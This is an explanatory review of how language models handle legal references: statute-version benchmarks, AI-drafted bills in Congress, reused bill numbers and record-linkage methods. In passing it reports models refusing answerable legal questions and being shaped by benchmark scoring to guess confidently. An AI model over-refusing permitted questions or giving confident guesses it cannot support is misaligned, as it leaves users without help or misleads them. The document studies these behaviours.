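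The table compares this task with two others. "Extended reasoning" is a setting that makes the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Name the version in force | Say whether a given version was in force | Put four events in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.96 | 66.88 | 98.40 |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 58.63 | 90.83 | 98.20 |
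| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.51 | 64.17 | 90.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, extended reasoning | 60.62 | 92.92 | 98.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.58 | 60.83 | 93.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extended reasoning | 57.74 | 90.83 | 97.40 |
| LegalOne-8B | 24.56 | 54.79 | 57.00 |
| LegalOne-8B, extended reasoning | 47.12 | 86.88 | 56.40 |

For the top models, the gap between naming versions and ordering events probably exists because naming a version requires them to recall the statute's history. To order events, they read the facts of a case, including the dates, and pick one of four sequences.

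The middle column is a yes-or-no task, so guessing would score about 50%. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 judged a given version correctly 91% of the time but named the right one only 59% of the time. These scores may be closer than they look, because a model that judges each of a statute's five versions correctly 91% of the time would get all five right only about 62% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

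### Right statute, wrong label

Most wrong answers in the version task named the right statute. On average, 85% of them were "tag only" errors, in which the statute is correct but the version label is missing or wrong. Li and colleagues sorted these errors for GPT-5.4:

| GPT-5.4 | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing label | 59.52% of tag-only errors | 30.32% |
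| Label added where the correct answer has none | 8.33% | 18.70% |
| Other wrong labels, such as the wrong year | 32.15% | 50.98% |
| Correct answers out of 452 | 271 | 265 |

With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out fewer labels but gave more wrong ones, and its number of correct answers fell slightly. A model can give more specific references without getting more of them right. A label such as "2009 Amendment" is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model has identified the right version, though a user may reasonably assume it has.

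Under the instructions, a name without a label meant the original version, so GPT-5.4's answers with missing labels were wrong answers, not abstentions. This makes it doubtful that the missing labels show caution, as Li and colleagues interpret them. GPT-5.4 may have omitted the labels because it was unsure, or because it believed the original was still in force.

The researchers call the added labels "hallucinated", but some could belong to real versions. A model that answered "2009 Amendment" to the 1998 question would be naming a real version that was not yet in force, which would be a wrong-referent error. A label for an amendment that never happened would be closer to a fabricated citation. The published categories combine these two kinds of error.

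Extended reasoning helped some of the weaker models. LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal text, nearly doubled its score. Added labels fell from 53% to 18% of its tag-only errors, while missing labels rose from under 1% to 50%, the opposite of the change in GPT-5.4's errors. No model scored above 61%, with or without extended reasoning.

These rates don't transfer directly to other legal systems. The Chinese test relies on labels for whole versions of a statute, but Congress often amends the United States Code one section at a time. A citation such as "26 U.S.C. § 63" has no version label. The test also measures knowledge of labels, not contents. A lawyer might know what the arbitration rules were in 1998 without remembering the name of any amendment.

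### Applying the law of the right date

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), researchers in Germany, tested models on the contents of statutes rather than their labels. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, they used a language model to write questions whose answers depend on the version of a statute. Two law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 of these questions and kept 312.

In one question, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol on March 3, 2017, and orders a blood sample without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the exception for traffic offenses only took effect on August 24 of that year. It would be lawful under the current text. The question doesn't mention an older version, so a correct answer depends on using the date to identify the rule that applied then.

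Five models answering from memory applied the right version of the law in 5% to 35% of their answers, depending on the model and the type of question. The highest rate was ChatGPT-5.2's on questions about a single older provision, and the lowest was Claude Sonnet 3.7's on amendments made after its training data ended. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades mostly agreed with a legal expert's on a sample.

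The remaining 65% to 95% included wrong-version errors, answers that relied on the wrong provision altogether, and refusals to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 single-provision questions, while ChatGPT-5.2 declined one. The instructions may have encouraged refusals because they limited models to the legal texts provided, and this part of the experiment provided none.

A model can reach the correct conclusion while using the wrong version of a law. On questions about recent amendments, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time, but none of its answers had fully correct reasoning. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so a model can be right by chance.

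An article of the French tax code can keep its number while its contents change. Under article 219, the standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. For *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) wrote 209 questions, each tied to a date, about less familiar figures in the code. Eleven models answering from memory gave both the right article and the right figure 3.0% of the time on average.

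This figure is not a general error rate, because Cymbler and colleagues removed every question that any of the models answered correctly in four attempts, leaving only hard ones. When they gave the models the version of the article that applied on the date in question, the average rose to 99.1%, so the models had little trouble reading old law once the right version was selected for them.

Accuracy also varies with the age of the version. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models recite articles of Chinese law as they stood in a given year, using 13 amendment versions from 2000 to 2025. All the models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones. The score measures how much the recited text overlaps with the correct text. If two versions differ only in a number, a model can recite the wrong one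 and still score highly, so we can't calculate from these scores how often models recited the wrong version.

### When the wrong version matters

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that 51% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite at least one provision that has since been amended or repealed. For Supreme Court decisions, the share was 67%.

They then had thirteen models answer questions based on real cases, using either the text in force at the time of the decision or today's text of the same section. Where the section had been amended, today's text lowered the average score by 0.25 points out of 10. This drop came entirely from amendments that changed the rule, which lowered the score by 0.45 points across 428 questions. The score did not fall on the 331 questions where only the wording had changed. Where the section had been repealed, there was no current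 text, and the score fell by 0.79 points.

Choosing the wrong version is sometimes harmless, but an error rate like the one for Chinese law counts harmless and serious mistakes equally. Checking only section numbers would detect neither, since the number is the same in both versions.

### AI-drafted bills in Congress

Wrong references also appear in legislation written with AI. In 2026 Politico reported that AI-drafted bills were straining the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers prepare bills for members. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, Politico's Owen Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. A person who had advised the office said its lawyers spend more time fixing such drafts than they would need to write them from scratch.

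Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, warned that wrong references to statutes are certain to put "thousands of bugs" into the law. Bills often amend existing law by replacing specific words in a named section, so a wrong reference can change the wrong provision. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* also mentions a lawyer who saw AI miscite earlier statutes. Both articles summarize the same Politico report, so they aren't independent evidence.

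These accounts are good evidence that the errors occur, since they come from people close to the work. Like the court records, they can't establish a rate, which would require counting both the AI-drafted bills and those among them with a wrong reference. The office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the current Congress, up 5.7% from 21,979 in the same period of the previous one, but this total doesn't show how many involved drafts written with AI. The lawyers may also remember the worst drafts best, and people who draft bills without AI make citation errors too.

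The reports also don't specify what kind of error the lawyers found. An "incorrect" reference might cite a section that never existed, a real section of the wrong act, or a section that has since been renumbered. Records from the office's software, which shows how a bill would change the US Code, might help distinguish these cases, but The Next Web reports no counts from the software. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that either chamber had voted on.

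### Labelling the references in a bill

To count wrong references in bills, researchers would first have to find the references. This is a form of named entity recognition (NER), in which a program marks the names in a text and assigns each one a type. Flynn, Obiso and Newman (2026), in *The GELATO Dataset for Legislative NER*, labelled 5,810 mentions of people, organizations, documents and other things in 131 bills from the 118th Congress. Several of their labels are for legal references:

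| Mention | Label | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 189 | Bill | Which Congress's H.R. 189 |
| section 102 of the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 | Reference | Which version of the section |
| (42 U.S.C. 4332) | Parenthetical | That this is the same provision as in the row above |
| American Rescue Plan Act | Public Act | Which public law has this name |

The label "Bill" is correct for "H.R. 189" in any Congress, so it doesn't identify which bill is meant. That takes a separate step, called entity linking, which matches the mention to the record of a particular bill. The dataset provides little practice in choosing between bills, because all 131 come from one Congress and the "Bill" label is used almost only for a standard line with the bill's own number.

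Even labelling the mentions is difficult. Flynn and colleagues trained several small language models on the data, and the best had an F1 score of 88.7 out of 100 for finding mentions and sorting them into six broad types. F1 combines precision and recall, as the LegalCiteBench retrieval scores do. The score fell to 67.4 when a second model had to choose a detailed type, such as "Bill" or "Reference". Labelling every mention correctly would still not answer any of the questions in the table's last column.

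### A test for bare bill numbers

None of these studies gave a model only a bill number, or a short title that two laws share, and checked which document it described. The Thai researchers also reviewed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions, none of which is built around bill numbers. So nobody appears to have measured how often models match a bare "H.R. 1055" to the wrong bill. The researchers concluded that none of the 53 grades which version of the law a model uses, but *LexKairos*, which is on their list, has a task that does.

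A small test would be enough for a first estimate. Researchers could draw 100 House bill numbers at random from those that each of the last five Congresses used, choose one Congress at random for each number, and ask about the bill in three ways:

| Wording | Example | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Number and Congress | "What would H.R. 1055 of the 118th Congress do?" | Whether the model knows the bill |
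| Number and a clue | "A newspaper from March 2023 mentions H.R. 1055. What would the bill do?" | Whether the model uses context to choose |
| Number alone | "What would H.R. 1055 do?" | Whether the model picks one bill, and whether it mentions that there are others |

Someone would then compare each answer with the official summaries of all five bills. The answer might describe the intended bill, another bill with the same number, a bill with a different number, or no real bill. The model might also decline to choose. Only an answer that describes another bill with the same number counts as confusion between bills that share a number. The first wording is a necessary control, because a model that has never learned about a bill will fail however precisely the user identifies it.

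The researchers would have to leave out bill numbers whose bills have nearly identical summaries, since an answer could fit more than one. They would also have to record when each model's training data ended, because a model can't recall a bill introduced later. With 100 questions per wording, the margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points, and 400 questions would halve it. The same design would work for shared short titles such as "RAISE Act", with the jurisdiction in place of the Congress.

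When users give only a bill number, the error rate also depends on which bill they mean. If a model always describes the same bill, its error rate is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of users who mean that bill. For example, a model that always answers "H.R. 1" with the tax and spending law of 2025 would be wrong 89% of the time if users were equally likely to mean any of the nine H.R. 1s since 2009, but 20% of the time if 80% of them meant the 2025 law. Measuring the error rate would take a sample of real questions from users who could say which bill they meant. Without one, researchers could still count how often a model mentions that the number belongs to several bills.

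## Why does a model settle on one referent?

If a model answers every question about "H.R. 1" with the same bill, the most likely reason is that its training text discussed that bill most. Tests on US court cases support this only indirectly. Other explanations address why the model names a bill instead of asking which one the user means. Much of the evidence for those comes from the names of athletes, cities and films, so applying it to bill numbers requires assuming that models treat them the same way.

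### The most written-about document

When a question contains no clues, a model has little to go on except how its training text used the identifier. A simplified formula for the probability that it gives to a referent *r* is:

P(*r* | identifier, context) ∝ P(*r* | identifier) × P(context | *r*, identifier)

The first factor on the right is the referent's share of past uses of the identifier, and the second is how well the context fits that referent. Without context, the second factor is about the same for every candidate, so the first determines which referent the model picks.

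A model can settle on one referent even when that referent is only slightly more common in its training data than the next. Suppose that 40% of the training passages about H.R. 1 concern the 2025 law, 35% the 2017 law, and the rest the other seven bills since 2009. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable continuation, so it would describe the 2025 law every time.

*Large Legal Fictions* has the best legal evidence that frequency matters. In one task, the researchers gave GPT-4 the name of a federal case and asked for its citation:

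| Court that decided the case | Wrong citation | Declined to answer | Right citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 68.9% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Courts of appeals | 46.8% | 52.7% | 0.5% |
| District (trial) courts | 27.0% | 72.9% | 0.1% |

The study did not count refusals as errors, so GPT-4's published error rate is lowest for the trial courts. The last column subtracts both errors and refusals, and it shows that GPT-4 almost never got those citations right.

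Across all tasks with a known answer, the four models in the study made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on trial court cases. Some of this difference comes from the questions, since a Supreme Court citation identifies the court but a Federal Supplement citation leaves 94 possible courts.

Comparing only Supreme Court cases avoids that problem. The researchers ranked these cases by PageRank, a measure of how central a case is in the citation network. Errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, but not for Llama 2. The models did worst on the Court's oldest and newest cases. Less would have been written about the newest ones by the time training ended.

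The researchers did not measure the amount of training text, and legal importance is an imperfect substitute for it. Among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers often consider the most influential.

When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models named a few justices far more often than those justices actually wrote them. Llama 2 overused Justice Story, and PaLM 2 overused Justice McLean, who is better known for dissents. A model's default answer may therefore be someone other than the most famous candidate.

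None of this shows that a model chooses the more written-about of two documents when they share an identifier. Tests on shared names usually supply context, which can outweigh how well known a candidate is. *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (Pons, Bilalli and Queralt, 2025) has GPT-3.5 choose among candidates for names in real documents. In the paper's example, the words "MTV awards" make "Justin" more likely to be a musician than Justin Trudeau. A test of the frequency explanation would have to remove such clues.

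The citation task in *Large Legal Fictions* comes close to doing so. It gave the model only a case name and, for the lower courts, the level of court. A model that gave the correct citation for a different *United States v. Jones* would have been marked wrong. The researchers published the models' answers, so someone could check how many of the wrong citations belong to a case with the same name, and whether that case is usually the more cited one.

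Models can also make errors about documents that rarely appear in their training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analysed facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Bills are similar, since a bill's subject can't be predicted from a number such as 1055. But the proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, so it could apply to "H.R. 1055 of the 118th Congress" but not to "H.R. 1055" alone.

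### Separating two Georgias

A model processes text in layers. Each layer recalculates a vector, or list of numbers, for every word or word fragment, using the text before it. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these vectors distinguish things that share a name. It measured whether the vectors for mentions of each thing formed a separate cluster, using mentions from about 160,000 sentences.

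In Llama-2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together at layer 0, before the model has used any context. By layer 8 they are clearly separate. For ambiguous names in general, the model's separation score rose from 0.38 to 0.87 between those layers.

The researchers measured a name's ambiguity by its entropy:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the name's uses that refer to thing *i*. Entropy is zero when a name always refers to the same thing and highest when its uses are evenly divided. By this measure, "H.R. 1" becomes less ambiguous if people mostly write about one of the bills, even though its candidate set stays the same.

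Context can separate the vectors for a name only if it comes before the name, because these models read from left to right. In the question "What would H.R. 1 do to Medicaid?", the vector for "1" contains nothing about Medicaid, although the vectors for later words can combine information about both. To let the rest of the sentence affect the name's vector, Sakata and colleagues fed in each sentence twice and used the vector from the second copy.

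A bare identifier doesn't show which referent the user means. If two people type "What would H.R. 1 do?", one meaning the 2017 law and the other the 2025 law, the model receives the same input and computes the same vectors at every layer. It could learn that the number has several referents, but it would need extra information, such as the earlier conversation, to tell which one each person meant.

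A model can choose the wrong referent even when the vectors are well separated. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the vector for a mention into a question that asked Llama-2 13B which of two things the mention referred to, such as San Diego or San Francisco. The model was right about 74% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well the vectors were separated.

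Different names for the same organization also made Llama-2 7B's answers less consistent. The researchers asked it when organizations were founded or where they were headquartered. It gave its most common answer 71% of the time if an organization's names looked alike, but 39% if they looked very different. Parallel citations, such as the eight for *Reid*, might cause similar inconsistency, but the experiment did not include legal citations.

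*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) says that language models have no built-in representation of entities, because they learn from strings of text without stable identifiers. This is consistent with the result for the two Georgias, because the vectors there separate only after the model has used the context. The model has no fixed identifier for the country, as a database would.

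Hu and colleagues had to supply such keys to build a database from a model's knowledge. Their system gave each entry an identifier and a short description, then used another model to decide whether a new mention matched an existing entry. For example, "Munich" in a list of an actor's notable works refers to the 2005 film, not the city. Of 100 sampled mentions that the system had matched to an entry with the same name, 98 were matched correctly.

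The system also had to compare descriptions for names like "Faculty of Law", which more than 300 entries share. Most of those descriptions presumably mention a university. Comparing descriptions would help less with the Illinois bills that all make "a technical change".

### Familiar names

Some models have internal features that mark a name as familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found them in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active for names the model could recall facts about, such as "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men". Another was active for unfamiliar names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

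Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest version of Gemma 2 decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent facts about a fictional player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. The model declined questions about seven well-known athletes, most of whom had a weaker familiarity signal. Weakening the signal for other well-known names caused more refusals. A separate signal in a later layer could suppress refusals without affecting familiarity, so name recognition and refusal seem to be separate steps.

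Extending these findings to bill numbers is an inference. The "known" feature responds to names the model can recall facts about, and nothing in the experiments suggests that its response depends on whether those facts belong to one thing. A model can recall many facts about "H.R. 1", so the number could activate the feature and suppress "I don't know" even though the facts come from several different bills.

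If this is right, models should decline more often for obscure bill numbers than for H.R. 1, although Congress reuses both. GPT-4 fits this pattern in the citation task, where it declined far more often for trial court cases than for Supreme Court cases. But the trial court cases were obscure, not necessarily ambiguous, and PaLM 2 and Llama 2 never declined at any court level.

A model can also contain signs that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. Before a model wrote anything, the study compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of a refusal.

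The gap between the two scores was usually larger for answerable questions, so it helped distinguish them from unanswerable ones, but it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the model that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A bare "H.R. 1" might produce a weaker signal to decline than the unanswerable questions did, since it has several good answers instead of none.

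### Writing a citation in pieces

Models write a citation one piece at a time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the general formula, in which the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it. For a case citation, this works out roughly as:

P(citation) = P(name) × P(number | name) × P(court and year | name, number)

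A model may produce a case name that suits the argument and a citation number that looks right for that kind of case, even though the two don't belong together. This could explain why ChatGPT cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348 (2d Cir. 1993)", when that number belongs to the asbestos case *Malcolm*. Volumes of the Federal Reporter appear in date order, so a model can learn which ones contain cases from 1993. But the subject of a case doesn't predict the page where the opinion begins, so the model has to have memorized the page number.

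The court and year in that citation also match *Malcolm*, as they would if the model had generated them to fit the number. One example can't establish that it did, since the Second Circuit decided many cases in 1993. The citation task is stronger evidence that the link between case names and citation numbers is weak, because GPT-4 was given the name of a real case each time and still rarely produced the right citation.

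Kalai and colleagues argue that writing word by word does not in itself cause errors. People also speak one word at a time, and the probability of any text can be calculated by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it. A model with accurate probabilities for the number, given the name, would usually write the right number. Writing the name first therefore helps explain why a wrong number ends up beside a real name, but the number is wrong because the model has a poor memory for page numbers.

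Order might matter more in answers about bills. Once a model has written "H.R. 1 is a tax bill", its next words will probably be about taxes too, and it becomes less likely to mention the voting and energy bills with the same number. The answer would then describe one bill consistently, which makes a wrong choice harder to notice.

The decision to answer seems to come before the first word of the response. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the model's preference at that point matched its later behavior in 97.6% of cases. The questions did not require choosing between items with the same name, so the result does not show when a model settles on one of several bills.

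### Rewards for guessing

After learning to predict text, a model goes through further training that favours some kinds of answer over others. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers want models to do well on popular tests, and that most of these tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

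Guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
Decline: 0

Guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. If a user were equally likely to mean any of the nine H.R. 1s since 2009, picking one would earn 1/9 of a point on average, while asking which one would earn nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, then giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. Guessing then has a positive expected score only if *p*, the probability that the guess is correct, is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so picking one of nine equally likely bills would score about −7.9 on average.

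Automated graders can create a similar incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how training can favour confident, detailed answers if the scoring program rates them higher. In the legal domain, the case-matching task in *LegalCiteBench* rewarded guesses by giving partial credit for naming the wrong case. The scoring in *Large Legal Fictions* has the opposite weakness, because a model that declined every question would have an error rate of zero.

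The calculation shows what would raise scores on these tests, but not how strongly the tests influence training. Developers also train models to decline to answer. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Google's training data for Gemma 2 included examples that encourage refusals. The ten models that Nguyen and colleagues studied favoured declining 32% of the answerable questions, which is hard to explain if training had only taught them to guess.

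Kalai and colleagues also show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before a later stage of training but less so afterwards. Probabilities are well calibrated when they match how often the answers are right. The change is evidence that later training can make a model's probabilities less accurate, but it doesn't show that benchmark scoring was the reason.

Penalties for wrong answers may not help much if a model overestimates *p*, because it could keep guessing even when the expected score is negative. *Large Legal Fictions* estimated each model's confidence from how often it repeated an answer. On average, GPT-4's confidence differed from its accuracy by 19 percentage points and Llama 2's by 42, mostly because the models were overconfident.

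The incentive argument helps explain why a model names one document, but not which document it names. The best guess is the most probable referent, and without context that is probably the one most common in the training text. Frequency could therefore explain the model's choice.

### Questions that assume one answer

A question about "H.R. 1" usually assumes that there is only one. *Large Legal Fictions* tested a related problem, whether models accept false assumptions in legal questions. Some questions asked what a judge had argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote. Others asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it never overruled. The table shows how often each model went along with the assumption:

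| Model | Invented dissent, Supreme Court | Invented dissent, courts of appeals | Invented overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 84.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 40.8% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

Llama 2 did well partly because it often responded that the case or the justice didn't exist, although both were real. In a separate task with a few worked examples, it classified every real case as nonexistent. Its low rates in the table are therefore not good evidence that it could detect a false assumption.

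In evaluations cited by Nguyen and colleagues, even leading newer models still did not reliably decline questions that had false assumptions or left out necessary details. *RefusalBench* (2025) contains examples of both. One question calls New York "the capital of Brazil". Another asks "What is his job?" about a passage that never says who "he" is, much like an extract from a bill that mentions "the Act" but leaves out its definition.

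A user who asks about H.R. 1 is making an incomplete assumption rather than a false one, because the bill exists but other bills have the same number. The tests on invented dissents involve a false assumption, so they are only indirect evidence about reused identifiers.

Accepting a question's assumption can also help a model find the right document. If a user asks when Illinois SB 3368 became law, the model can choose the only bill with that number that was enacted. But a user who wrongly believes that the chatbot bill passed might ask the same question, and accepting the assumption would then lead the model to the wrong bill.

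### An experiment with an invented legislature

Real bills make it hard to separate these explanations, because a famous bill appears in more training text and also has a more familiar number. Researchers could avoid this by writing texts about an invented legislature and adding them to an open model's training data. The texts would cover 400 bill numbers, each shared by two bills from different sessions.

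In one copy of the model, the first bill with each number would have nine times as many texts as the second. In another copy, the ratio would be reversed. The researchers would then train two versions of each copy to answer questions, one with no penalty for wrong answers and one with a large penalty. With the resulting four models, they could vary one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What the researchers would change | Result that would support it |
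|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Which of the two bills has more training texts | The model's usual answer switches to the other bill |
| Representation | Whether the question gives the session before the number, after it or not at all | The vectors for the number separate only when the session comes first, and accuracy falls when it comes later |
| Recognition | The strength of the "known" feature | The model asks or declines more often when the feature is weaker, but favours the same bill when it answers |
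| Writing in sequence | The first few words of the answer, which the researchers supply | The rest of the answer describes whichever bill those words fit |
| Incentives | The penalty for wrong answers in training | The model asks or declines more often when the penalty is larger |
| Accepting the premise | "What would Bill 212 do?" or "Which bills have had the number 212?" | The model describes one bill for the first question but lists both for the second |

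Another 100 bill numbers, each assigned to only one bill, would show how often the model failed because it hadn't learned a bill's contents. Small models trained on invented bills may behave differently from the largest commercial ones. Outside researchers usually can't change the training or internal features of commercial models, but they could vary the wording of questions about real bills and the position of the clues.

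## How does record linkage decide whether two records describe the same thing?

Statisticians were matching unreliable references long before language models existed. A census office, for example, has to decide whether two forms with slightly different names describe the same person. The standard method compares the records field by field, adds up the evidence, and leaves unclear pairs for a human to review. The same calculation measures how much a clue such as "tax" or a date narrows down which bill "H.R. 1" refers to.

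### Births and marriages in British Columbia

In 1946 the American health statistician Halbert Dunn wrote that every person creates a "Book of Life", whose pages are official records such as birth and marriage certificates. He called assembling the pages "record linkage". *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a review of the field by Binette and Steorts (2020), explains that Dunn saw this as an administrative problem. If every record carried the person's birth certificate number, clerks could look the number up. But many records have no such number, and a number that restarts every two years, like a bill's, would not be enough to link records.

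Howard Newcombe and colleagues published the first computer method for record linkage in 1959. They wanted to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. The two sets of records had no common identifier for the couples, so the program compared surnames, initials, birthplaces and ages. In one pair, the husband's surname is "Ayad" on the marriage record and "Ayot" on the birth record, and one of the wife's initials differs, but her surname, his initials and both birthplaces agree. According to Binette and Steorts, the program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

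### Weights and thresholds

Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), turned Newcombe's approach into a mathematical model that is still in wide use. For each field, the model has two probabilities:

m = P(the field agrees | the records describe the same thing)
u = P(the field agrees | the records describe different things)

Typing errors and changes of name keep m below 1, and coincidence keeps u above 0. For example, two unrelated people share a birth month about one time in twelve, so u for that field is about 0.08. If clerks record the month correctly on both forms 97% of the time, m is 0.97.

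The weight of a field depends on the result of the comparison:

Field agrees: log₂(m / u)
Field disagrees: log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))
Field missing from either record: 0

In the birth month example, agreement has a weight of about 3.5 and disagreement about −4.9. The program adds up the weights of all the fields. Each additional point in the total doubles the odds that the records match.

The program then compares the total with two thresholds. It declares a link if the total is above the upper threshold, a non-link if it is below the lower one, and a possible link, which a person reviews, if it is in between. Winkler, in *Matching and Record Linkage* (1993), gives the example of two entries in a list of farms, "John K Smith, Jr, Rural Route 1" and "John Smith, Rural Route 1". The second John Smith could be the same farmer, his father or his grandfather, and the existing fields can't show which,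 however they are weighted.

A program can estimate m and u without anyone labelling pairs as matches or non-matches. Fellegi and Sunter showed that three independent fields are enough. The seven unknowns are three values of m, three of u and the number of matching pairs, and counting how often each pattern of agreement and disagreement occurs across the fields gives seven equations. Current software alternates between estimating which pairs match and recalculating m and u.

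### What the optimality theorem proves

The user first sets the maximum share of non-matching pairs that the program may link and the maximum share of matching pairs that it may declare non-links. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule based on the same comparisons can stay within these error limits and leave fewer pairs undecided.

The proof ranks every possible pattern of agreement and disagreement by a likelihood ratio:

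R = P(pattern | match) / P(pattern | non-match)

Linking the pairs with a given pattern uses up part of the allowance for false links. The patterns with the highest ratios capture the most true matches per unit of that allowance, so the best rule links pairs from the top of the list down until the allowance runs out. It also declares non-links from the bottom up until it has used the allowance for missed matches. The patterns left in the middle are the possible links. If applying a decision to every pair with a certain pattern would exceed an allowance, the rule applies it to a random share of those pairs.

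"Optimal" in the theorem refers to the amount of human review, not to a low error rate. The theorem takes the choice of fields as given and assumes that the probability of each pattern is known. Winkler notes that in real applications the result depends heavily on how accurately these probabilities are estimated. The theorem does not require the fields to be independent, but the sum of their weights equals the logarithm of R only if the fields are independent both among matches and among non-matches.

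The US Census of Agriculture suggests how much the Fellegi-Sunter model helps in practice. In 1987, under improvised rules, 28.9% of the records in the census mailing list went to clerks, who spent 14,000 hours on them. In 1992, with a program based on the model, 19.7% went to clerks, which took 6,500 hours, and the whole process found more duplicates (20.9% of the list instead of 14.1%). The newer program also handled typing errors better, so the model doesn't account for all of the improvement.

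### Rare names and skipped comparisons

Agreement on a rare name is stronger evidence than agreement on a common one. Suppose that a share *p* of people have a certain name. Ignoring errors, two records of the same person both have it with probability *p*, and two records of unrelated people both have it with probability *p*². The likelihood ratio is therefore:

*p* / *p*² = 1 / *p*

Agreement on a name that one person in 100 has gives a ratio of 100, or a weight of 6.6, while agreement on a name that one person in 100,000 has gives a weight of 16.6. Binette and Steorts use "Xander" and "John" as examples of a rare and a common name. In case law, agreement on *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* would count for much more than agreement on *United States v. Jones*, which is a more common case name.

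Comparing every record with every other is impractical for large lists. Two lists of 300,000 businesses make 90 billion pairs, but Winkler explains that it may be enough to compare the 30 million pairs with the same ZIP code. This restriction is called blocking. Newcombe's program blocked on a phonetic code that is the same for similar-sounding surnames, such as "Ayad" and "Ayot".

Blocking treats every pair outside the blocks as a non-link without comparing the records. Fellegi and Sunter calculated that this lowers the rate of false links and raises the rate of missed matches. Looking up a case by volume and page is a strict form of blocking, and it can miss matches in the same way. When a lawyer typed volume 216 instead of 276 for *Vela v. City of Houston*, the right decision was outside the block, so comparing names or dates within the block could not have found it. A second search blocked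 on the case name could have found it.

### Which "H.R. 1" does an article mean?

Suppose a newspaper article mentions "H.R. 1" without naming the Congress, and ten Congresses each have a bill with that number. The figures in this example are invented.

A program would block on the bill number to get the ten candidates. Right and wrong candidates then all agree on the number, so m and u are both 1. The number's weight is therefore log₂(1) = 0, and it doesn't help the program choose among the candidates.

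The article has two other clues. It describes the bill as a tax bill, and its date can be compared with the period in which Congress was considering each candidate:

| Clue | m | u | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill number | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| "Tax" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1/9 |
| Date | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 1/19 |

To turn a ratio into a probability, the program also needs the odds before it looks at the clues. If the ten bills are equally likely, the odds for any one of them are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies these prior odds by the ratios:

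"Tax" alone: 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a probability of 50%
"Tax" and date: 1/9 × 9 × 19 = 19, or a probability of 95%

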